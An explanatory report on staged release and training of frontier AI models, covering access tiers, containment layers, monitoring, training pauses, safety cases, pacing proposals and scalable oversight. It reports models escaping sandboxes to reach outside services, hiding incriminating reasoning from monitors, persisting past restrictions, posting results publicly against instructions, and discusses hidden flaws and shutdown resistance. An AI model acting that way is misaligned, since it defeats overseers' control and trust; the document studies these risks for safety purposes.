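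About 50 partners had access at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass risky requests to an older model.

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model inconveniences a legitimate user less than refusing it. A biology student whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic can therefore set the classifier to flag more requests than it could if every flagged request were refused. But nobody has proved that the classifier recognizes every dangerous request, or that a series of harmless-looking requests can't be dangerous in combination.

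| Step | Who had access | Published evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 partners | A system card (a report on tests of the model) and the discovery of thousands of serious flaws | How likely it was that a partner would misuse the model or a thief would get hold of it |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners | How many of the flaws were still unrepaired |
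| Later in June | The public, with classifiers | More than 1,000 hours of attempts to defeat the safeguards, without a universal jailbreak | How often determined attackers would succeed over months |

The number of flaws found is evidence of the model's ability and of the benefit to defenders, but it doesn't measure the risk of giving more people access. The head start also depends on repairs, because attackers can still use a flaw that a partner has found but not fixed.

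The hours of attempted jailbreaks are more direct evidence about risk. If every hour had an equal and independent chance of success, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about one per 330 hours. A public model faces attackers for far longer than that. The hours were also not all equal, since the UK's AI Security Institute made progress in a brief test.

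Anthropic has kept the split between public and restricted models. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with different safeguards. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access, depending on their work. According to Anthropic, existing Glasswing members move into the tier called Specialized Access, and each tier includes new models as they come out. The company can check an organization once and rely on that check for longer, but checking an organization doesn't measure what the next model can do in its hands.

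### OpenAI's three settings

Both releases began long after the models had started to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore starts with research, then moves to internal deployment and finally to external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the document allows a model to move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

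| Setting | Where the model works | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and tests | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The work of outside people and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

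Alignment here means the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm, least of all during training, so in research it relies on three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates each job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models test these barriers by continually trying to break through them.

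Monitors also check everything a frontier model produces in research. On September 20, they detected within 15 minutes that an agent had sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. A person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

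OpenAI has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in the September case, most of the delay came after a person had started to review the alert, and a faster switch would not have shortened the review. In August, OpenAI had expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least when the monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI now describes automatic stops for any research model that reaches the internet. These avoid the wait but also interrupt work when the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

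Before a model leaves isolation for internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. OpenAI also turns on the classifiers planned for the public version. Before external release, it adds tests and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, investigators can look for patterns across many accounts that a check on a single conversation would miss.

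### Models that only the staff use

Internal use is a deployment because the model acts on real systems. An assistant that can change a company's source code can damage the company even if no customer uses it. It may also damage the company's software for supervising it. OpenAI's framework therefore covers important agents that only its own staff use, and it requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability.

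Research models can be riskier than public ones in some ways. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI points out that they haven't finished safety training, that they take vast numbers of actions nobody looks at individually, and that researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the break-in.

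Staged release bears on a debate that became public in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees doubt the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

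Another proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products based on them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* had already mentioned the similar option of releasing technologies that an AI system has developed instead of the system itself. This would keep the model away from malicious users, and the company could monitor all of the model's work. But it does little to protect against a model that resists its own developers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

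The employees are anonymous, but OpenAI's published results support part of their concern. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. The monitors have therefore become less reliable, although in OpenAI's tests Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

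Keeping a model internal could also reduce outside scrutiny, because companies usually publish their test results when they release a model. But they can also publish results for a model they withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with its system card for Mythos Preview. In November 2026, four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

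### Thresholds without a limit on harm

Conformal policy control calculates how far a policy may move given a tolerance for harm, whereas a safety framework prescribes safeguards for a dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. Its test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes it for leaving very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

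OpenAI sets a numerical target for how effective each safeguard must be, and under its *Frontier Governance Framework* it estimates the probability and severity of harm from several kinds of risk. These estimates are weaker than certified bounds, which come with a confidence level and assumptions that others can check.

Most of the evidence for Astra compares it with Sol. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. In a simulation of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol.

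Astra therefore did better than the baseline on these measures, as safe policy improvement requires, but it is also a much more capable hacker. If it misbehaves half as often and each incident does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by half. Astra's refusal of 91.5% of forbidden requests is also only one layer of protection. Suppose separate classifiers catch 99% of the forbidden requests that Astra fails to refuse. If the two layers fail independently, about one forbidden request in 1,200 gets through. If a clever wording defeats both at once, the figure could be close to one in 12.

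A numerical bound on severe harm would be hard to produce, because no practical test is long enough to measure very rare disasters directly and attackers adapt to the safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, the structured arguments that other industries use for such risks, as still an aspiration for AI training. Thresholds have an advantage over the statistical methods because they can trigger protection as soon as a model shows a dangerous ability. Conformal policy control needs a baseline that already takes the relevant actions, along with records of those actions and their harms.

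### What only use can teach

The companies' main argument for releasing models before such a bound exists is that some risks and benefits appear only in use. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of employees a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and monitored the results. The model kept trying when it met restrictions that earlier models had accepted. It also took series of actions in which each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the result. The existing tests had missed both problems.

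OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows the model's whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. The small stage worked as intended, although a few weeks of limited use cannot establish a very low failure rate.

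*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* extends this argument to misuse by outsiders. If a company keeps the model on its own computers, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before any large-scale misuse occurs, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for fraud or routine hacking, where the first cases are limited and visible. It is much less convincing for a pathogen, because the first serious misuse could itself be catastrophic.

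OpenAI's framework reserves its strictest tracking for harms that are felt immediately or can't be remedied. Withdrawing the model after such a harm can only prevent further harm, so evidence about these risks has to come from sealed tests, vetted users, or early failures that do little damage. OpenAI accepts that future risks may be unacceptable even given the benefits, and lists controlled settings and access for trusted users among the possible responses.

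Even a small internal stage can have effects that the company can't reverse. During the trial of the long-running model, OpenAI told it to post the results of a programming contest only on the company's internal message system. The model also submitted them to the contest's public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the new method and used it in a series of record-setting entries. This information was harmless, but instructions for a weapon could spread the same way.

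## Deciding when to train and use a more capable model

Training a more capable model is also a step in the expansion, but a company can't test the model beforehand because it doesn't exist until training is under way. During reinforcement learning, the model may already run code and use tools. The company therefore has to decide long before release whether training may continue and whether the new model may help build its successor.

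Developers should decide separately whether a model may help train its successor, because the effects of that help can remain after the model is switched off. Suppose the supplier of the shop's assistant uses one model to grade the next model's practice answers, and the grader tends to give high marks to replies that promise customers too much. The next model will learn to make such promises, and switching off the grader won't undo the habit. If that model then grades its own successor, the habit can spread further.

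### A safety case for a training run

In guidelines published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a company continues any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is normally an argument that a system is safe to deploy in a given context. A model in training has no customers or settled use, so its safety case has to cover whatever it might do on the company's research computers and what it could do if it escaped them.

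The guidelines described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ask for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, people and programs review the training data, and AI agents find and repair faulty practice tasks in which a model could score well without doing the work. The team also tracks whether the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. For containment, the team secures both the sandbox and the computers that run it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of everything the agents did. The monitors must reliably catch known kinds of misbehavior, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

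Another team member then writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps in the case and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to respond to the report. The reviewers are the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The company needs a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw.

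After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing parts of the training and checking whether the misbehavior still appears. The company publishes the findings when the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so it can remove the effects. With such records, the shop's supplier could find the answers its faulty grader had marked and retrain the next model without them.

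The guidelines cover who must approve a run in more detail than how much evidence is enough. Three vetoes also give less protection than three independent reviews would, because all three reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal gap, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. Without that independence, the true figure could be much closer to 50%. The dissenting report helps with this problem if its author can run new tests instead of only rereading the old results.

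In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the engineering methods behind safety cases carry over to advanced AI at all. Engineers first draw a boundary around the parts of the world they are responsible for, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, usually for its intended use and not against attackers. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Unlike the parts of a bridge or a pump, a model in training may itself search for a way across the boundary.

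### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It didn't claim proof, but it acted because it couldn't rule the ability out after tests and expert assessments. It slowed Astra's development and, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. When the danger is severe, acting before there is proof is safer, since a company that waits will have trained the model further in the meantime.

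It stopped some work after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and more in September after a research model reached an outside chatbot.

| When | What stopped | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more secure way to run code, then a review of each type of work |
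| Summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| From August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Confirmation that the fixes worked, and further attempts to break them |

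Before these incidents, OpenAI had monitored the runs it considered riskiest, but not every run with tools. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools by models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity for each token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. Much of the research stayed paused until engineers moved it to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research.

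The September escape came about a month after OpenAI described these changes, so at least one environment still had a gap. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown also failed. The later guidelines might not have fixed this, because they call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an alert, and someone had quickly acknowledged this one.

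OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training. Starting a new run is the closest thing in training to returning to the baseline, because it discards whatever the model learned in the failed run, but it also means repeating the work. At the end of September, the company also dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

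OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI develops (quoted in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The people who want to resume are the ones who judge whether they are confident, and OpenAI gave no figure that outsiders could check. By October 23, OpenAI had published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes how it resumed frontier training with stronger defenses.

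### Waiting before a model helps with the next

Because such judgments are uncertain, some proposals also require a fixed delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines a law for frontier AI companies that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and the overall pace of development. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. For instance, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

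Anthropic has started with shorter delays of its own, a 14-day trial and a delay of at least six weeks before pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. A delay before pretraining postpones the creation of the next model, while a delay before use keeps a model that already exists from working on its successor.

Measurements by METR, the organization that evaluates AI models, show how these periods compare with the pace of progress. METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), it found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over a wait of d days, the trend therefore grows by a factor of

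2^(d/110).

METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which gives the following figures if the trend continues.

| Wait | Growth factor on trend | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 | 29.5 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.30 | 35 hours |
| 60 days | 1.46 | 39 hours |
| 90 days | 1.76 | 48 hours |

The middle column shows roughly how far a company that freezes its work would fall behind the trend. It also shows how far the AI helping with research would lag behind the newest model if every model had to wait that long. A 14-day wait makes little difference by either measure, but a 90-day wait creates a gap of most of a doubling. The factor doesn't measure how dangerous the extra ability is, and even a small rise in ability may take a model past an important threshold.

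Waiting produces evidence about a model's safety only if people spend the time testing it. Suppose evaluators can carefully check 20 records of long tasks a day. In 14 days they can check 280, and if none show misbehavior, the 95% upper limit on the rate of misbehavior is about 1.1%. If they still find none, the limit falls to 0.25% after 60 days (1,200 records) and 0.17% after 90 days (1,800 records). If nobody tests the model, the evaluators know no more on day 90 than on day 1. Waiting without testing still slows development, which gives governments and other companies more time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model any safer to use.

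The extra days matter most for faults that take time to appear. If a model misbehaves only after working on a task for a week, a 14-day wait is long enough for two such tasks in a row. Evaluators can run many in parallel, but they still need time to understand a strange result, change the test and run it again.

Outsiders also need to know when the wait began. Wang has proposed that a company file with an auditor the fingerprint of a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file. Almost any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it. If the company later presents a checkpoint that matches, the auditor knows that this exact model existed on the filing date, without having held a copy.

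The fingerprint cannot prove that the company left the model unused during the waiting period, so the auditor would also need records of what ran on the company's computers. The rules also have to specify how much further training restarts the waiting period, because the fingerprint changes completely even if the model barely does. If any further training restarts it, companies may hesitate to repair a fault they find in the second month.

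Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, wants a much longer delay. One version of the proposal would make companies wait until a model is six months old before using it for AI research. On METR's trend, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. Other versions would limit the computing power spent on AI research, or ban companies from using any model made after January 2026 for that research.

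Westover sees these as stopgaps until researchers have a better science of risk assessment. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, and the pressure to continue is strong, so a weak case is likely to pass. A rule about deployment also misses other dangers, such as the theft of a new training method from a company that never deploys the model. A company that promises to stop only when things become dangerous may be unable to stop quickly enough. A fixed lag avoids many of these problems because an auditor only has to check dates. But it delays a safe model just as long as a dangerous one, and Westover accepts that a pause can last too long, letting an adversary get ahead or postponing the benefits of AI.

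### Limits that rise as safeguards improve

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that this limit would rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. At each threshold, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model.

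This limit stays in place until a company meets the condition, whereas a fixed wait ends on a set date regardless of test results. The proposal is therefore closer to stepwise expansion, with capability being what expands. It does not specify where the thresholds lie or what a company must show to pass the check, which are also the hardest parts of a safety case.

The limits need a measure of capability that different companies can share. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

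(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, if a model gives the next four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, their product is 0.000625 and the perplexity is about 6.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.3 equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, and the lowest possible value is 1.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a measure. It needs no human graders, it usually improves steadily as models get bigger and train longer, and it never reaches a ceiling as exam scores do. To compare companies fairly, an auditor would have to use the same text for all of them, keep it out of their training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

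Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at planning or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It may even make the model's predictions worse, because training has moved the model away from the way people write.

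Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company under a limit gains by making its model look weaker than it is. It could, for instance, train less on the kind of text in the test while still teaching the skills it wants. The objection most relevant to safety is that if the limit restricts prediction, companies will look for progress in reinforcement learning, which it barely restricts. Reinforcement learning is also the stage in which models learn to exploit faulty rewards, and in which OpenAI's containment failed in September. Using perplexity together with other tests, as OpenAI intends, partly addresses this, but then the limit depends on those other tests.

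### Using trusted models to train their successors

A company that waits still needs a way to judge the new model's work, which people may be too slow to check or may not understand. The previous model, which the company has already tested, could help. If each trusted model can supervise a slightly stronger one, the company could come to trust each new model in turn, as in the induction behind stepwise expansion.

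Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed an early version of this approach, called iterated amplification, in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the current model. The person combines the copies' answers, and the next model learns to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of this new model then help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats.

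In the shop, a clerk might split "Should we pay this claim?" into whether the parcel arrived, whether the customer has claimed before and whether the policy covers the item. Once a model has learned to answer the whole question, the clerk can use copies of it to investigate a suspicious group of a hundred claims. Nobody has to judge an answer that is much harder than the ones before it. The method requires that people can split the task into parts, and that small errors don't grow as later models learn from earlier ones.

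The 2018 experiments used artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and a simple program took the place of the person. The models learned to solve these problems without anyone giving them the final answers. Judgments about a new training method often don't split into parts as neatly as these problems do.

Weak-to-strong training doesn't split the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on answers from a weak one and measured how much of the strong model's ability came through:

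share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher)/(strong model with correct answers − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 80% and a strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks when it had a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and a training method that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's. But students recovered only about 10% when they were trained to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. This weaker result is more relevant because the task is closer to what a company needs when it trains a model to behave well.

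These students also had no reason to hide anything. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied oversight of an opponent, using games in which a weaker model had to supervise a stronger one that was trying to win. They also calculated how well oversight would work through a chain of models, where each model is supervised by the one before it and then trusted to supervise the next. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side would normally win ten of eleven games, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debates but 10% when the task was to find a flaw hidden in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. If an operator needed two such chains to succeed in a row, the chance would fall to about 27% even in debates.

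AI could speed up research on this problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a team of Claude agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods on small open models. Their best method recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for methods that human researchers had tuned. However, when Anthropic tried the agents' approach on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

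OpenAI plans to rely much more on AI helpers. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways to keep people involved in the self-improvement process. The company also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

How far a company can rely on a model's help depends on whether people can check its reports. Before resuming frontier training in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the research environment, and they found new routes to the internet. Engineers can confirm such a route by trying it, even if they don't trust the model that found it. They have much less to check if a model reports no route, and a model hiding one for later use would give the same report. Similarly, when a model reviews its successor's training data, people can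 check a problem it reports more easily than a report that there are none.

### Who pays when one company waits

A company that waits puts itself at a disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. If it stops for 60 days and its rivals stay on METR's trend, their models' time horizons grow by a factor of 1.46. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and they describe OpenAI's own pause as a competitive setback. With shared limits, each company would at least know what its rivals must do.

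Amodei answers that competition also spreads good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is his own account. A practice that attracts staff and is easy to adopt also spreads more easily than one that delays a product by three months. Amodei concedes that the effect works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His support for a law suggests he doesn't expect example alone to be enough.

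He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. Condon reports that in September 2026 President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Westover replies that the American lead of several months is larger than it looks, because much of China's progress builds on American work. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, though probably by less.

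Companies could also agree among themselves. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rivals at a staff meeting in September, but that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI has since promised to work with other companies on common standards, with or without government support, and to seek international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

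Such agreements carry a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law addresses a real concern, since customers lose if rivals agree to hold back better products. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

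Any shared rule also needs someone to check that companies follow it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They can look at training records and failed experiments that a company would not publish. One objection is that evaluators depend on the company that lets them in, so the rules for OpenAI's pilot cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

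Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak and weakened accountability to outsiders. They are parties to the dispute and say that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, the dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is also weaker, because its author has to criticize a run that senior managers want. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as evidence against relying on the companies' own controls.

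David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is usually that large companies ask for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. How strong it is depends on whom the law covers. A waiting period that applies only to models beyond the current frontier would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first, while expensive audits for every developer would protect them.

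Westover worries that safety cases will be too lenient towards the leading companies. Safety cases are complicated and have no agreed standard, so an auditor could approve a dangerous model, or favor one company over another, without breaking any clear rule. The company would then continue as before, with official approval. Embedded evaluators and published findings make such leniency harder to hide, but they don't supply a standard, and without one an evaluator who objects to a training run can only offer a competing judgment.

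## Whether safe behavior at one level predicts the next

An evaluator deciding whether a training run may continue can study how earlier, weaker models behaved, but not how the finished model will behave. Stepwise expansion therefore depends on using a system's behavior at one level to predict its behavior at the next. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has paid claims under $20 for a year without a mistake, and the shop now wants to let it pay suppliers' invoices of up to $50,000. Whether that record is good evidence of how the assistant will handle invoices depends on why it behaved well.

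### What has to stay the same

Safe behavior at one level predicts safe behavior at the next only if the same causes produce it at both. One assistant might pay claims correctly because it checks each one against the carrier's record. Another might have learned that claims with a tracking number from the shop's usual carrier are nearly always honest. Both could go a year without a wrong payment, but only the habit of checking records would help with invoices.

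The assistant must also have no reason to act differently when it can do more. A cashier who has never taken $20 from the till may be honest, or may be planning to embezzle more later and unwilling to risk the job for so little. A simple program that sorts claims can't hold back in this way, but a system could if it pursues some goal beyond the present task and can reason about what it will be allowed to do later.

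Any harm from the current step needs time to show before the shop decides on the next one. A few weeks without visible problems are weak evidence against a delayed harm, such as a fraudster's bank details being entered on a supplier's account.

Finally, the shop has to be able to reverse the step. This limits the harm from a wrong prediction, though it doesn't make the record a better predictor. If the bank holds every large payment for three days, the shop can misjudge its assistant and still keep its money.

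Neither conformal risk control nor the clean-record formula can detect a system that treats large payments differently when the records contain only small ones.

### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop gives a 10% probability to the assistant being flawed and then watches 10,000 runs without a mistake. If c is the chance that a flawed assistant would produce such a record, Bayes' rule gives

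probability of a flaw = 0.1c/(0.1c + 0.9).

If a flawed assistant slips once in 1,000 runs on average, the probability c that it completes 10,000 runs without slipping is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045. Observing 10,000 clean runs therefore lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about five in a million.

If a flawed assistant misbehaves only when the stakes are higher, its record on small claims will always be clean. Then c is 1, and the probability stays at 10% no matter how many more clean runs on small claims it completes.

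In practice the shop won't know which kind of flaw to worry about. The table shows how much of the original 10% remains after 10,000 clean runs if some share of it belongs to flaws that appear only at higher stakes.

| Share of possible flaws that appear only at higher stakes | Probability of a flaw after 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
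| All | 10% |

Further runs at low stakes barely change these figures, except in the first row. The remaining doubt is almost entirely about higher stakes, and the shop has to settle it with another kind of evidence.

Trials with real invoices would quickly show whether an assistant diverts large payments, but a flawed assistant could take $50,000 on the first trial. If a flawed assistant would divert half of all large payments, ten correct large payments would cut the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.01%.

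Simulated invoices avoid that risk, but the assistant may recognize them. Suppose a flawed assistant recognizes 90% of simulated invoices and behaves well on those, but diverts half of the rest. Each simulation then has a 5% chance of exposing it, and 100 clean simulations lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 0.07%. Partial recognition therefore means that more simulations are needed, but they still provide evidence. This calculation assumes that the assistant recognizes each invoice independently. If every simulated invoice has the same telltale feature, the assistant may recognize all of them, and the probability stays at 10%.

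### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the most capable systems will resemble the assistant whose flaw stays hidden. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that training depends on scoring a model's outputs, and nobody can score outputs that kill the people doing the scoring. Developers therefore have to train a model under conditions where people would survive its misbehavior, and the resulting alignment has to carry over to conditions where misbehavior would be fatal.

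Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect that safe behavior at one level won't predict safe behavior at the next. A more capable system has more options in the outside world, and probably new ways of thinking, so problems can appear that no weaker system had. Others may return after an early fix seemed to have removed them. A weak system, for example, has neither the skill nor the occasion to deceive its developers by deliberately looking more aligned. Most importantly, a system won't seriously consider overpowering its developers until it expects to succeed. Developers can simulate that situation for a weaker model and train it to behave well there, but Yudkowsky expects such training to produce a local fix that fails in a much more capable system.

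He also expects many of these failures to occur together after a sharp gain in ability, and he cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behavior served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced very quickly by evolutionary standards, and people invented things such as contraception.

Yudkowsky's essay also considers starting with a safe but useless system. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does nothing to stop another developer from building something dangerous a few months later. He thinks that no task is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to prevent this. A cautious developer would therefore have to enter dangerous conditions at some point, where a bad enough error would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks researchers would find methods that work if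 they had a century and unlimited retries.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "alignment might not carry over" to "it almost certainly won't". Evolution is a single case, and it differs from machine learning in ways that may matter. Developers can inspect a model's internals and test it in invented situations, though imperfectly. Evolution involved no such checks on humans before they developed technology. But even the weaker claim undermines the induction from one level to the next, which requires a reason to believe that good behavior carries over.

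### A shutdown that may come too late

Safety frameworks deal with untested levels by requiring a developer to stop when a model reaches a dangerous ability. But Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that by the time developers find that a system's general capability is dangerously high, it may already be able to prevent them from shutting it down. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to do this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

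The threshold did not come too late for Astra, since OpenAI could still pause training, but nobody knows how much later would have been too late.

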